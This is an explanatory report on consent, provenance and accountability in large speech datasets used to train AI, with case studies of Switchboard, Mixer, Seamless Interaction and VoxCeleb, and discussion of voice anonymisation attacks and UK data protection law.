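# Data governance and transparency in large speech datasets used to train AI systems

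## How recorded speech becomes AI training data

A speech corpus, or speech dataset, is a collection of voice recordings, usually with transcripts and some information about the speakers. Developers use them to train and test AI systems that transcribe, translate, answer or imitate speech. Some recordings are made specifically for a corpus. Others come from telephone calls, audiobooks, podcasts and videos made for other purposes, and the people heard in them often never learn that their voices are in a corpus.

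A single entry can be very small. One entry in LibriSpeech, a corpus of about 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings, contains clip 1272-141231-0000 and the transcript "A MAN SAID TO THE UNIVERSE SIR I EXIST". The rest is metadata, the information kept with a recording, and consists of a speaker number (1272) and an audiobook chapter number (141231). A developer can use the speaker number to find other clips by the same reader, but the entry doesn't give the reader's name, age or accent. The *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, the corpus's description page on the hosting site Hugging Face, leaves the question "Who are the source language producers?" unanswered, and users must agree not to try to identify the speakers.

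Developers need different speech data for different products. Speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text, learns from audio matched with transcripts. Speaker recognition tests whether two recordings contain the same voice, so it needs several recordings per person. Speech synthesis needs clean clips of many voices, and current systems can imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio. Conversational models learn when people pause, interrupt or murmur agreement, which requires a separate track for each speaker. Telephone corpora can supply separate tracks, but Fisher, a standard one, contains about 2,000 hours of audio, while leading speech generators train on millions of hours. *DialogueSidon* (2026) gives this shortage as the reason for turning to internet audio.

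Developers also have a technical motive for scraping, the automated copying of recordings from websites in bulk, because internet audio can make speech synthesis models better at spontaneous speech. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) points out that people reading aloud tend to sound tenser and more formal than they normally do. *Emilia* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes by training two synthesis models on about 46,000 hours of English internet speech and separate versions of the same models on 45,000 hours of audiobooks. On formal readings the results were mixed. On spontaneous speech, the internet-trained versions made fewer word errors (6.6% against 7.7% for one model, 7.4% against 8.2% for the other) and came closer to the target voice. Adding data also helped, though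 the gains levelled off at around 100,000 hours.

### Why a voice is harder to anonymise than text

The sound of a voice identifies the speaker, so deleting names, a first step in anonymising text, is not enough to anonymise a recording. Software can recognise a speaker from a voiceprint, a list of numbers computed from a clip of their voice. Two clips of the same person produce similar lists. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a voiceprint as being as identifying as a fingerprint, and some laws class voiceprints as biometric data.

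Voice anonymisation tools typically separate the words from the voice and regenerate the sentence in another voice. The words are unchanged, so they still reflect the speaker's habits of vocabulary and phrasing. In a study of telephone conversations, *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could match speakers from transcripts alone even when the voice was fully disguised, and that the attack improved with more utterances. Paraphrasing the transcripts with a language model reduced the attacker's performance to roughly chance, but the resulting recording contains sentences the speaker never said. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) found that, with five anonymised utterances per speaker, combining sound with wording cut the attacker's error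 rate by more than 15% compared with sound alone.

Stronger disguise also often damages intonation and emotion, a trade-off that *DiffAnon* (2026) traces through successive rounds of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for anonymisation tools. Intonation and emotion make conversational recordings valuable, so dataset makers have a reason to leave voices unaltered. The competition's test is demanding. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the attacker has the same tool as the user and several samples of the target's speech, which seems a fair assumption for anyone with a podcast.

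Metadata increases the privacy risk of speech recordings. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, measured how often an attacker can single out exactly one record in a set of anonymised recordings. Some attempts succeed by chance, because a description that fits each of *n* people with probability 1/*n* will fit exactly one of them with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is about 0.37 when *n* is large. For speakers with one utterance each, an attacker who had only the audio scored 0.380, barely above chance. Adding a small census area and a household size raised the score to 0.718, which was 0.340 above the chance level for the smaller group of candidates. The study used real voices but made up the addresses, distributing 22,024 speakers over the census areas of a single English district, so it is better evidence that metadata adds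 risk than of how much it would add in any actual corpus.

### The processing steps

Provenance is the record of where a recording came from and what each organisation did to it. Every processing step can remove detail from that record, as two corpora with unusually full descriptions show. Emilia holds about 101,000 hours of speech from video and podcast platforms, and DuplexChat is a collection of two-person podcast conversations. The order of the processing steps varies somewhat between projects.

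A dataset maker, the organisation that assembles and releases a corpus, must first obtain recordings by recording people, taking over existing recordings or scraping them. For *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) selected the English and Japanese feeds from PodcastIndex, a public list of podcasts, and downloaded the episodes, more than a million of which contributed to the corpus. A podcast feed supplies descriptive tags and a link to the audio, but not the terms of any agreement between the host and a guest. Unless the dataset maker saves the website's conditions on the day of the download, nobody can easily check later what they allowed. Keeping such a record is feasible at least for YouTube, because Google offers a lookup service that shows, without a login, whether a video is open to training by outside companies.

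Next, software detects speech and drops the silence, music and noise. Before this step, He and colleagues strip out background music, while Nakata and colleagues discard music shows and any episode longer than three hours. Closing credits read over a theme tune, or an opening notice that a call is being recorded, make poor training clips, but they may be the only evidence of who was speaking and on what terms.

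Separating the speakers, which engineers call diarisation, means working out who spoke when. The tool in Emilia's pipeline computes a voiceprint for each stretch of speech and groups the similar ones, so a project can process the voiceprints of everyone in a recording even if it isn't meant to recognise anyone. The tool gives each speaker a code with no name attached. If the software treats each recording separately, a person who appears in two programmes gets two codes, and there is no single entry to look up if they ask for their voice to be removed. For DuplexChat, another model rebuilds each voice on its own track, so the speech in the finished corpus is partly reconstructed.

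The recordings are then cut into clips, which in Emilia last between 3 and 30 seconds. After this step, only a file name or metadata field links a clip to the original programme. The sample entries on the dataset card for *Emilia* contain a clip, a transcript, a duration, a speaker code, a language and a quality score, but no title or web address. The makers provide a separate list of addresses for people who want to rebuild the corpus, so a determined researcher may be able to trace a clip, but a talk show guest who wonders whether the corpus includes her voice has little to search for.

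People or another model can write the transcripts. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Software generated 28% of the annotations, a category that includes transcripts and labels, and crowds of mostly paid workers supplied 23%; for 12%, the documentation did not specify a method. Emilia's transcripts come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but the sample entries have no field recording that, so a reader cannot tell from an entry whether a human ever listened to the clip. A badly placed cut also spoils the transcript that follows. *PersianVox* (2026) addresses this by requiring two recognition models to agree, although both can make the same error.

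Filtering removes clips that don't meet set standards. He et al. drop clips whose language the software identifies with less than 80% confidence, clips with poor sound, and clips with an unusual speaking speed. In their trial, less than 40% of the hours of audio remained after filtering.

| Stage of the Emilia trial | Clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings | 4,383 | 667 |
| After separating speakers | 431,876 | 516 |
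| After cutting into clips | 207,709 | 522 |
| After transcription | 172,923 | 440 |
| After filtering | 96,117 | 258 |

None of these filters concerns permission. Projects that do consider it tend to check once, at the start, for a whole collection. The *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), for example, draws on two sets of YouTube recordings under Creative Commons licences, then selects by length and language.

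Removing duplicates can lose information, because two copies of a recording may carry different licences or name different uploaders. Nakata and colleagues delete repeated feed addresses before downloading anything, which saves work but misses the same episode under a different address. Emilia's six listed steps include no duplicate check.

Packaging puts the clips and metadata into files and attaches a licence. Permissions can be unclear at this stage, as on Emilia's own page, which covers two sets of recordings with different terms. The original corpus is for non-commercial use only, while a later extension, which He and colleagues built from an existing collection of openly licensed YouTube recordings, allows commercial use. The page's machine-readable licence field lists only the looser terms, so a developer who filters datasets by that field would wrongly treat about half the audio as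 available for commercial use. Nakata and colleagues more cautiously published only web addresses and timings, with code that lets each user download the audio again.

After a corpus is packaged, people usually make derived datasets from it by selecting, cutting, relabelling or combining its recordings. One such dataset, *Emilia_annotated*, adds fields for gender and pitch, without speakers available to confirm them. Another, *Emilia EN Pocket Mimi continuous latents*, replaces the English audio with numerical encodings for training a synthesis model. Its owner repeats the non-commercial condition and the copyright notice, so some information carried over, but the dataset is one step further removed from the speakers.

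### The chain of organisations

A recording typically passes through six sets of hands, though one company may play several of the parts.

| Link in the chain | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | That the call, reading or interview took place | Which corpora and models use it |
| Uploader or service | Who spoke, and what they agreed to | Who has copied the recording |
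| Dataset maker | Where the audio came from, and how it was processed | The speakers' names and agreements |
| Hosting site | Which accounts upload and download | Whether the dataset maker had permission |
| Developer | Which corpora went into the model | Who the speakers are |
| Business customer | What the product does | Which corpora lie behind it |

Researchers must give their name, email address, employer and supervisor to download the Emilia speech dataset, so its makers know more about each user than about any speaker. The terms let researchers share the dataset with colleagues who accept the same conditions.

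Descriptions of speech data get shorter further along the process. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a developer's report on a conversational model, attributes "millions of hours" of training speech to "diverse sources", but is much more specific about its studio recordings with professional voice actors. A business that buys a product built on such a model can know little more about the data than the developer has written down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI supply chains generally: knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, probably for commercial reasons, and never reaches the user. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), each supplier may also be responsible only for the component it directly controls.

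### Owning, licensing, accepting terms and consenting

Four kinds of permission are easy to confuse. Take a podcast episode in which a host interviews a guest.

The host or a production company normally owns the copyright in the recording. Having a copy does not change who owns the copyright. Emilia's makers, for example, state that they do not own the copyright in the audio they distribute.

A licence is the owner's permission to copy and use the recording, and it does not cover the rights of a guest who speaks on it. A 2012 draft from Creative Commons, which writes standard open licences, excluded privacy, publicity and data protection law from the licence's scope. A corpus can also carry a licence that its maker had no power to grant, and Hutiri and colleagues warn that a licensed dataset may still have ownership problems.

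Source terms are the conditions set by the website that hosts the episode. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting that lets outside companies train AI models on a video. The setting is off by default, and the terms of service forbid unauthorised use. Both the creator and any rights holders must allow the training, according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*. A guest who is neither the creator nor a rights holder has no control over the setting.

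Consent is the speaker's informed agreement to a stated use of their voice. A guest who agreed to an interview agreed to be heard by an audience, but whether that agreement covers training a speech synthesiser depends on what the host told them. The ethics statement for DuplexChat covers copyright and lets individuals or rights holders request removal. This is a real remedy for people who know they are in the corpus, but it is not equivalent to asking them first, and Nakata and colleagues describe no step for contacting speakers.

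### The accountability gap

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between two parties. The first must explain its conduct to the second, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. An accountability gap, as the term is used here, is a point in the chain where no organisation can or must answer for a use of someone's voice, either because the records are gone or because no law or contract requires an answer.

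Contracts can shift legal risk to a dataset's users without helping them reduce it. Emilia's users accept full responsibility for what they do with the corpus and promise to cover its makers against claims, but they have no contact with the speakers and no warranty that the material is free of infringement. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls this kind of dispersed responsibility the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it becomes very hard to say who should answer for a harm.

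Researchers disagree about whether such gaps can be closed. Much of the earlier research treats them as obstacles that better standards and audits can remove. Nguyen and colleagues object that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer, however hard the participants try, and that some organisations benefit from keeping it that way. For speech corpora, standards and audits seem more likely to work at the collection stage, when a dataset maker can easily save a web address, a licence and a consent form, than after copies have spread and the original records are missing, because nobody can later recreate an agreement that was never kept or never made.

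Each of the ten cases below shows a different way that speech gets from a speaker to a model, or a different remedy for what was lost in the process.

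## Switchboard and Mixer: paid telephone conversations

Switchboard is a collection of American telephone conversations that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991 with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Mixer is the series that later replaced it. Callers in both signed up, knew they were being recorded and were paid, so they were better informed than a podcast guest whose voice ends up in a scraped corpus. But they agreed 15 to 36 years ago, before anyone could copy a voice from a few minutes of audio.

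### Recording the calls

*Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes about 2,400 telephone conversations, nearly 260 hours in total, among 543 people (302 men and 241 women) from all over the United States. A caller rang a computer, the "robot operator", which played instructions, dialled a second participant, introduced one of about 70 topics and recorded the two voices on separate channels until the conversation ended. It never paired the same two people twice or gave anyone the same topic twice.

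The Linguistic Data Consortium, a data archive at the University of Pennsylvania, took over distribution and then collected more calls itself. Graff, Canavan and Zipperlen (1998) list 3,638 five-minute calls in *Switchboard-2 Phase I*, and Graff, Walker and Canavan (1999) list another 4,472 in *Switchboard-2 Phase II*. For the third phase, the collectors wanted native English speakers from the American South to make at least ten calls each on a variety of landline handsets, according to the consortium's *New Release from the LDC* (2002). The variety was useful because speaker recognition software has to recognise a person on an unfamiliar phone.

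*A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues, 2025) describes how pay changed from Switchboard to Mixer. Switchboard participants got a free call and a fixed payment, which in 2005 was $1 a minute for up to ten minutes' talk with a friend. Once most people had mobile phones, a free call was little incentive, and Mixer paid per call, with bonuses for completing the series. Callers were supposed to discuss the suggested topic but withhold personal information.

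Mixer also covered more languages. For its third phase, more than 2,900 people made calls in 19 languages, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Leschanowsky and colleagues connect the choice of languages with US military and security interests. Later phases concentrated on American English and brought people into a laboratory for interviews and readings. For Mixer 7, the consortium recorded 222 people in 2010 and 2011, partly with an array of 14 microphones. It published the resulting 12,321 hours of audio in September 2025, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC January 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Most users therefore got the recordings about 14 years after they were made. Much of the audio is probably the same speech recorded by different microphones.

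### Access by signed agreement

Both collections passed an institutional ethics review, and the consortium kept names and contact details separate from the recordings. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite the University of Pennsylvania's guidelines, which fit the consortium's own collections better than the original calls at Texas Instruments.

Developers must sign a licence agreement to get the audio. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Licensing* page, universities, government members and non-members may use the data only for non-commercial linguistic research and education. A company may develop commercial technology only with data it received while it was a member. Non-members may not test commercial products on the recordings. The consortium's users also include security agencies. CoreTrustSeal (2021), which certifies data archives, lists the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security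 and Justice among the sponsors of programmes the consortium supplies.

Leschanowsky and colleagues give the membership fee as $3,850 for universities and $27,500 for companies. Organisations that joined or renewed before March 2026 got 10% off that year's fee. The price of a single corpus varies much more. Leschanowsky and colleagues quote $100 to $300, but ISLRN's *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (2014), an entry in a registry of language datasets, lists $3,000 for non-members and a reduced rate of $1,500. The Linguistic Data Consortium had earlier cut the price of Switchboard-1 from $10,000 to $2,000, according to its *SWITCHBOARD-1 Price Reduction* (2000). Mixer 7 is available only to members.

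This arrangement helps accountability because the consortium can know who received the audio and on what terms. But the contract is between the consortium and the user, so a caller who objects to a particular use has to persuade the consortium to act.

The agreement also doesn't cover all the data from the calls. OpenSLR, a download site for speech resources, offers Switchboard transcripts that their makers released without licence restrictions. The consortium gives away transcripts of 1,155 conversations with labels for questions, answers and other speech acts, and it put tables describing the speakers and calls online in 2007. Anyone can therefore read what many of the callers talked about without paying or signing the agreement.

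### Identifying a caller

Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed 673 speaker recognition papers published at one major conference between 2012 and 2021. Test sets drawn mostly from Switchboard and Mixer dominated the field until VoxCeleb, a free corpus of celebrity voices taken from YouTube, overtook them. Leschanowsky and colleagues then examined the metadata.

Switchboard has fields for age, gender, years of education, country of birth and where the speaker grew up. Mixer adds occupation, ethnicity, height, weight, smoking status and information about the speaker's family. Other researchers have since used Mixer to estimate age and detect smokers from the voice, and to predict demographic traits from word choice. The callers' details thus helped researchers learn to infer the same details about other people.

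More than 80% of Mixer speakers did not report whether they smoked, and 99% left out their degree or family information. The metadata therefore reveals less about most speakers than the list of fields suggests, but it still reveals a lot about those who answered everything.

The conversations may be a bigger problem. In the two Switchboard collections of mobile phone calls, most conversations were about hypothetical situations or domestic politics, with prompts about smoking bans, the minimum wage and personal wishes. In some Mixer interviews, staff used an informal style borrowed from sociolinguistics and encouraged people to describe past events. Mixer 5 interviews covered family and personal history. It is hard to see how anyone could discuss these things while withholding personal information. Leschanowsky and colleagues know of no effort to redact the calls, though the consortium has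 removed possible identifying details from some transcripts of Egyptian Arabic calls that it released in October 2025.

Within a few turns of one published Switchboard transcript, a reader learns one caller's first name, age, current town and home town, and her father's former employer. The other caller mentions that her sister's husband has just taken a particular senior post at a named university. Only one person would have held that post at the time, so a reader could identify him from staff records or an old newspaper, and through him his wife and the caller.

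Metadata can narrow the search further. Suppose a table listed sex, year of birth and height for 222 speakers, the number in Mixer 7. Two sexes, 40 birth years and ten height bands give 800 possible combinations. If the speakers were spread evenly across them, the chance that no one else shared a given speaker's combination would be (1 − 1/800)^221, or about 76%. Real speakers cluster, especially around student age, so the true share of unique speakers would be lower. To put a name to a unique speaker, someone would still need an outside source that contains the same facts, such as an alumni list.

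Callers can now also be identified from their voices. In 1990, matching a caller to another recording would have taken a trained listener. Today, someone with the audio can compute a voiceprint and compare it with voices in online videos and podcasts, which often name the speaker. Keeping names in a separate file was a sensible precaution when recordings could not easily be traced to callers, but it now protects them less.

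### Whether the callers' consent still holds

Leschanowsky and colleagues ask whether Switchboard and Mixer participants would still agree to take part if they understood what voice cloning can do. They mention an Australian journalist who cloned their own voice from four minutes of audio and used the clone to get into their own government accounts. Switchboard-1 has 260 hours of audio from 543 people, an average of about 29 minutes each.

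The danger to these callers seems modest. The audio is of telephone quality, and the speakers are now more than 30 years older, so a clone might not fool a relative or a bank. A fraudster would also find it easier to copy a voice from social media than to sign an agreement with an archive. Mixer 7 is a greater worry because its recordings are more recent and some come from laboratory microphones.

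Consent depends on the stated use as well as the chance of harm. The consortium said the Switchboard collections were for converting speech to text, identifying speakers and languages, and detecting speech. Anyone who accepted those purposes accepted that software would learn to recognise voices. Generating speech in a caller's voice is a different use, and in 1990 it probably seemed too remote for anyone to think of asking about it.

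A defender of the archive could argue that researchers can never list every future use, and that requiring fresh consent for each one would make old corpora unusable. That seems right for uses close to the original ones. In late 2025 the consortium gave free copies of Switchboard-1 to two doctoral students, one working on simulated conversations and the other on spoken dialogue systems. Either could study the timing of turns without reproducing any caller's voice, and few callers seem likely to object to that. Training a synthesiser to imitate a caller's voice is much harder to defend on the original consent. But the consortium's general terms distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use, and a university could clone a voice for non-commercial research.

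The consortium could ban cloning in future agreements. It could also ask the callers about cloning if it still has their contact details, which the maker of a scraped corpus usually can't do. Neither step would easily affect existing copies, because under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Membership Benefits*, members acquire perpetual rights to the data they license, and companies keep their commercial rights.

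### Disguising the voices

Voice anonymisation would let researchers keep the conversations while removing the voices that someone might clone. Some tools replace a numerical description of the speaker to regenerate each sentence in another voice. Others transcribe the speech and generate new audio from the transcript, which discards almost everything about the original voice.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge organisers measure privacy by attacking the disguised audio with speaker recognition software. The software scores how similar two recordings sound, and the attacker chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as the same person. Raising the threshold means fewer strangers are wrongly accepted but more true matches are wrongly rejected. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. If the software wrongly accepts 20 of 100 pairs of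 strangers and wrongly rejects 20 of 100 true pairs, the equal error rate is 20%. A rate near 0% means the disguise has failed, and a rate of 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing.

The organisers measure usefulness partly by word error rate. A speech recognition model transcribes the disguised audio, and they compare the result with what the person said:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

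Here *S* is the number of words replaced by a wrong one, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the number actually spoken. If "I moved to Boise last spring" comes out as "I moved to boys last spring", the rate is one in six, or about 17%. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the 2026 protocol, which trains the recognition model only on undisguised speech. A disguise that distorts pronunciation therefore scores badly. Another model classifies the speaker's emotion. The organisers calculate the share it gets right for each emotion and average those shares.

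Thirteen teams submitted 36 entries to the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* reports that systems that transcribed and resynthesised speech anonymised it almost perfectly but lost much of the emotion. Strong privacy often required complex neural networks. The paper also recommends that separate teams build the anonymisation systems and the attacks, since a good score against one standard attacker is weak evidence of protection against a more inventive one. An attacker might use accent, which *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) examines. This is a concern for Switchboard-1, which has detailed labels for its speakers' dialect areas.

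Anonymising the voices in Switchboard and Mixer is at best a partial remedy. It could work for training speech recognition, where the words matter most, but it would defeat the purpose of a speaker recognition corpus, which needs each person's voice to stay recognisable. It would also leave in the personal details that callers mention, such as a brother-in-law's new job.

### A recent comparison: Seamless Interaction

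Meta recorded a much larger set of paid conversations between June 2024 and May 2025. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in ten American cities, where pairs of adults talked for an hour in response to written prompts.

| | Switchboard-1 | Seamless Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 543 | 4,284 |
| Hours | About 260 | 4,065 |
| Material | Voice, by telephone | Voice, face and body, mostly in the same room |
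| Removal of private content | None known | Moderators, human reviewers and AI models |
| Access to recordings | Signed agreement, usually for a fee | Free download for non-commercial use |

Every participant signed a consent form covering the collection and use of their voice and image. At the start of each session, a moderator read an introduction that gave the goal as "to study how humans use visual cues in communication". This was accurate but incomplete, because the project's main product was software that animates artificial people. The consent form may have been more explicit, but someone who remembered only the introduction could reasonably think they had taken part in a psychology study.

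Meta appears to have handled private content far more carefully than the makers of Switchboard did. Moderators told participants not to give names, addresses or phone numbers, and were instructed to have any slips cut from the recording. Their list of subjects to avoid included health, religion, political opinions and criminal records. Human reviewers then watched a random 30-second clip from each video, and two AI models checked all 14,000 hours of raw footage, one using transcripts and the other using the video. Meta removed any interaction that a reviewer or either model flagged as sensitive, several hundred hours in total.

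The models still make mistakes. Measured against the human reviewers' labels, they scored 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Some prompts also invited personal stories, such as a time the participant had been unfairly criticized. Meta's *Modeling natural conversational dynamics with Seamless Interaction* (2025) says that about a third of the conversations were scripted, which reduced the risk of personal disclosures. But these conversations were improvised, mostly by professional actors, and Agrawal and colleagues write that the actors drew on their own experiences.

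Participants are also easier to identify than Switchboard's because the videos show their faces, so disguising their voices would do little to hide who they are. The metadata includes the relationship between the two speakers, such as friends, colleagues or romantic partners. It also includes personality scores for the 2,260 people who chose to fill in a questionnaire.

The datasets differ most in access. The terms in Hugging Face's *Seamless Interaction Dataset* let anyone copy, adapt and share the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. Nobody has to sign an agreement with an archive, so Meta has less control than the consortium over where copies go. Meta also cannot revoke the Creative Commons licence for people who follow its terms.

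Other developers soon used the recordings. *DyaPlex* (2026), a model that generates speech and body movement together, was trained on 3,435 hours of them. For *moshika-rl-seamless*, the French laboratory Kyutai extracted up to 2,000 segments for each of four conversational skills and used them to train two models that talk with people in real time. Recordings of participants who had heard that the project was about visual cues were now being used to train a voice assistant to hold a conversation.

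## VoxCeleb: celebrity voices taken from YouTube

VoxCeleb is a pair of speech datasets that researchers at the University of Oxford made from YouTube videos of celebrities. Like Switchboard and Mixer, it was designed for speaker recognition, but the people in VoxCeleb never signed up and were not paid. Within about three years, VoxCeleb was the most widely used data in the field. Oxford has since stopped distributing the audio, but copies still circulate and developers still use models trained on it.

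### Building the corpus

Earlier speaker recognition corpora consisted mostly of telephone and laboratory recordings. The Oxford researchers wanted thousands of speakers, recorded with background chatter, laughter and poor microphones. Labelling so many clips by hand would have been slow, so they used face recognition to put names to the voices. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) describes the first corpus, and *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) describes the second. An utterance here is a clip of one person speaking, about eight seconds long on average.

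| | VoxCeleb1 | VoxCeleb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 1,251 | 6,112 |
| Utterances | 153,516 | 1,128,246 |
| Hours | 352 | 2,442 |
| Source videos | 22,496 | 150,480 |
| Male speakers | 55% | 61% |
| US speakers | 64% | 29% |

VoxCeleb's creators began with lists of names from two datasets of celebrity photographs. The first corpus used 2,622 names from VGG Face, all of which were popular search terms and appeared in the Internet Movie Database. The second used more than 9,000 names from VGGFace2, including actors, athletes and politicians.

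Software then searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 50 results, or the top 100 for VoxCeleb2. Nagrani and colleagues applied no other filter at this stage, so they took videos regardless of licence. Filtering by licence is possible, since VoxTube, a later speaker recognition corpus, uses only YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence.

Next, a face detector found the faces in every frame and linked them into tracks, each following one face through a shot. Another model compared the mouth movements in each track with the sound to work out which visible person, if any, was speaking. This also removed dubbing and voice-overs. A face recognition model then checked that the speaker was the celebrity and not someone else, such as an interviewer. For VoxCeleb2, the face check came before the speaking check.

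The speaking check and the face check were both set strictly. In tests for VoxCeleb1, neither produced a false match at the chosen setting, but the speaking check missed 39% of genuine cases and the face check missed 27%. Of up to 131,100 downloaded videos, 22,496 contributed clips, and more than half of the names dropped out.

People often upload the same interview to YouTube more than once, so VoxCeleb2 added a step to remove duplicates. It computed a voiceprint of 1,024 numbers for each clip, compared clips of the same speaker and deleted one of any pair that were almost identical. It also took each speaker's citizenship from Wikipedia as a rough guide to accent, and found it for all but 428 people in the dataset.

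VoxCeleb labels each clip with the speaker's name, almost always correctly, whereas Emilia gives each speaker only a code. Accurate names make VoxCeleb useful for speaker recognition, but they also let anyone identify the speakers without further work.

### How it became the standard

Leschanowsky and colleagues found that more than half of the evaluations published at the conference they studied in 2020 and 2021 used VoxCeleb1. Many used a subset of just 40 speakers whose names begin with E, most of them American men. Leschanowsky and colleagues think free access probably helped VoxCeleb spread, since most users had to pay for Switchboard and Mixer.

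VoxCeleb's makers also ran an annual competition from 2019 to 2023. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Huh, Chung and colleagues, 2024) explains that entrants in the competition's main track could train only on the larger portion of VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 speakers. These entrants all had the same training data, so a better score was evidence of a better method.

Flaws in a corpus spread when a field relies on it this heavily. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, tested two models that the organisers had released as starting points for entrants. Both performed worse for women and for speakers from outside the United States. The pipeline may be part of the cause. If the face recognition model does worse on some groups, more of their clips fail the check and the corpus contains less of their speech.

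Hutiri and Ding mention that older people in Mexico can use speaker recognition to prove by telephone that they are alive, so that they receive their pensions. An error in such a system could leave someone without a pension, though Hutiri and Ding do not show that the Mexican system used VoxCeleb.

### Oxford's privacy notice

VoxCeleb's makers did not ask the speakers for consent. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, the makers first justified the corpus by saying that the videos were publicly available. The makers later added a privacy notice to their website that relies on Article 14(5)(b) of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law.

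Article 14 applies when an organisation gets personal data from a source other than the person, such as YouTube. The organisation must tell people who it is, where it got their data, why it is using them and on what legal basis. A separate article sets out what it must tell people when it collects data from them directly.

Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR excuses an organisation from giving people information about its use of their data if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. The organisation must still protect people's interests, including by making that information public, which is presumably why Oxford put a notice on its website.

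The article is narrower than Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest when they describe it as allowing data processing for scientific purposes. An organisation that doesn't have to inform people still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 for using their data. For a university, this would normally be a task in the public interest. MaiNLP, a research group at LMU Munich, names this basis in its *Privacy notice for the use of the Donate Speech Corpus*.

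The exemption also leaves the rules on biometric data in place. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify a particular person unless an exception applies. A voiceprint computed to recognise someone is biometric data, as is the equivalent description of a face, but a voice recording alone is not. VoxCeleb's makers matched faces to names, and its users compute voiceprints, so both probably need an exception. One exception covers scientific research with safeguards. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it is harder to apply when a broadcaster or a fan uploaded the interview.

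It is debatable whether informing the speakers would have taken disproportionate effort. Reaching more than 7,000 people would have been a large job for a small research group. But the researchers knew everyone's name, and many celebrities have agents whose contact details are easy to find. The claim to the exemption would be much stronger for a corpus with anonymous speaker codes.

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 77* (2025) has since rewritten the duties to inform people and moved this exemption to a different part of Article 14, so Oxford's reference is to the older text. Organisations must now consider the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards when judging whether informing people would take disproportionate effort. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says in *What are the research provisions?* that all the Act's data protection changes are in force.

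The Act also defines scientific research broadly. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) include privately funded and commercial work, provided it can reasonably be described as scientific. Penningtons' *Using personal data in research*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's guidance, lists four criteria, including a scientific objective such as a meaningful improvement in technology. A company developing a better method of speaker recognition could qualify, but checking the voices of a bank's customers seems much harder to describe as research. Those who qualify must also meet the safeguards in ICO's *What are the research, archiving and statistics provisions?* (2026), a draft the regulator released for consultation in February 2026.

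In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the regulator considered scraping for AI training high-risk because people usually don't know it is happening. It concluded that developers could generally rely only on "legitimate interests", a lawful basis that requires them to show that they need the data and that their interests outweigh those of the people affected. A developer that could have licensed recordings or collected them directly would have to explain why it scraped them instead. Because the response concerns generative models, it applies more directly to a company training a speech synthesiser on VoxCeleb than to Oxford's original research.

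Oxford's notice also can't satisfy the legal obligations of everyone who downloads the corpus. Each organisation that decides how to use the recordings needs its own lawful basis and its own reason for not informing the speakers. Other jurisdictions may require more. Illinois, for example, requires written permission for voiceprints.

### The argument over consent

The researchers' main argument is openness. Huh and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to train and test a model without paying, and a shared corpus lets a student check a large company's result. The speakers were also talking in public, often to promote their work, so their clips seem less likely to reveal something private than a Switchboard call. Because hours of their speech are already online, VoxCeleb probably adds little to the risk that someone will clone their voices.

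Leschanowsky and colleagues question whether the research exemption should apply. They point to the sensitivity of voice data, the field's military and security origins, and the use of speaker recognition in surveillance. They also ask whether scraping voices now threatens people's security as well as their privacy, much as publishing their credit card details would.

Some of the criticism comes from the same Oxford group. Andrew Zisserman, one of VoxCeleb's makers, co-wrote *PASS* with Asano, Rupprecht and others. The paper introduced a collection of images without people because large web datasets had ethical and technical problems, including "personal information taken without consent".

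The privacy objection is weaker because the speakers are celebrities, but it still applies, since giving an interview is not consent to biometric research. The surveillance objection also concerns people outside the corpus, because a model trained to tell actors apart can be used on anyone. Consent from every speaker in VoxCeleb would therefore not settle whether the technology is acceptable.

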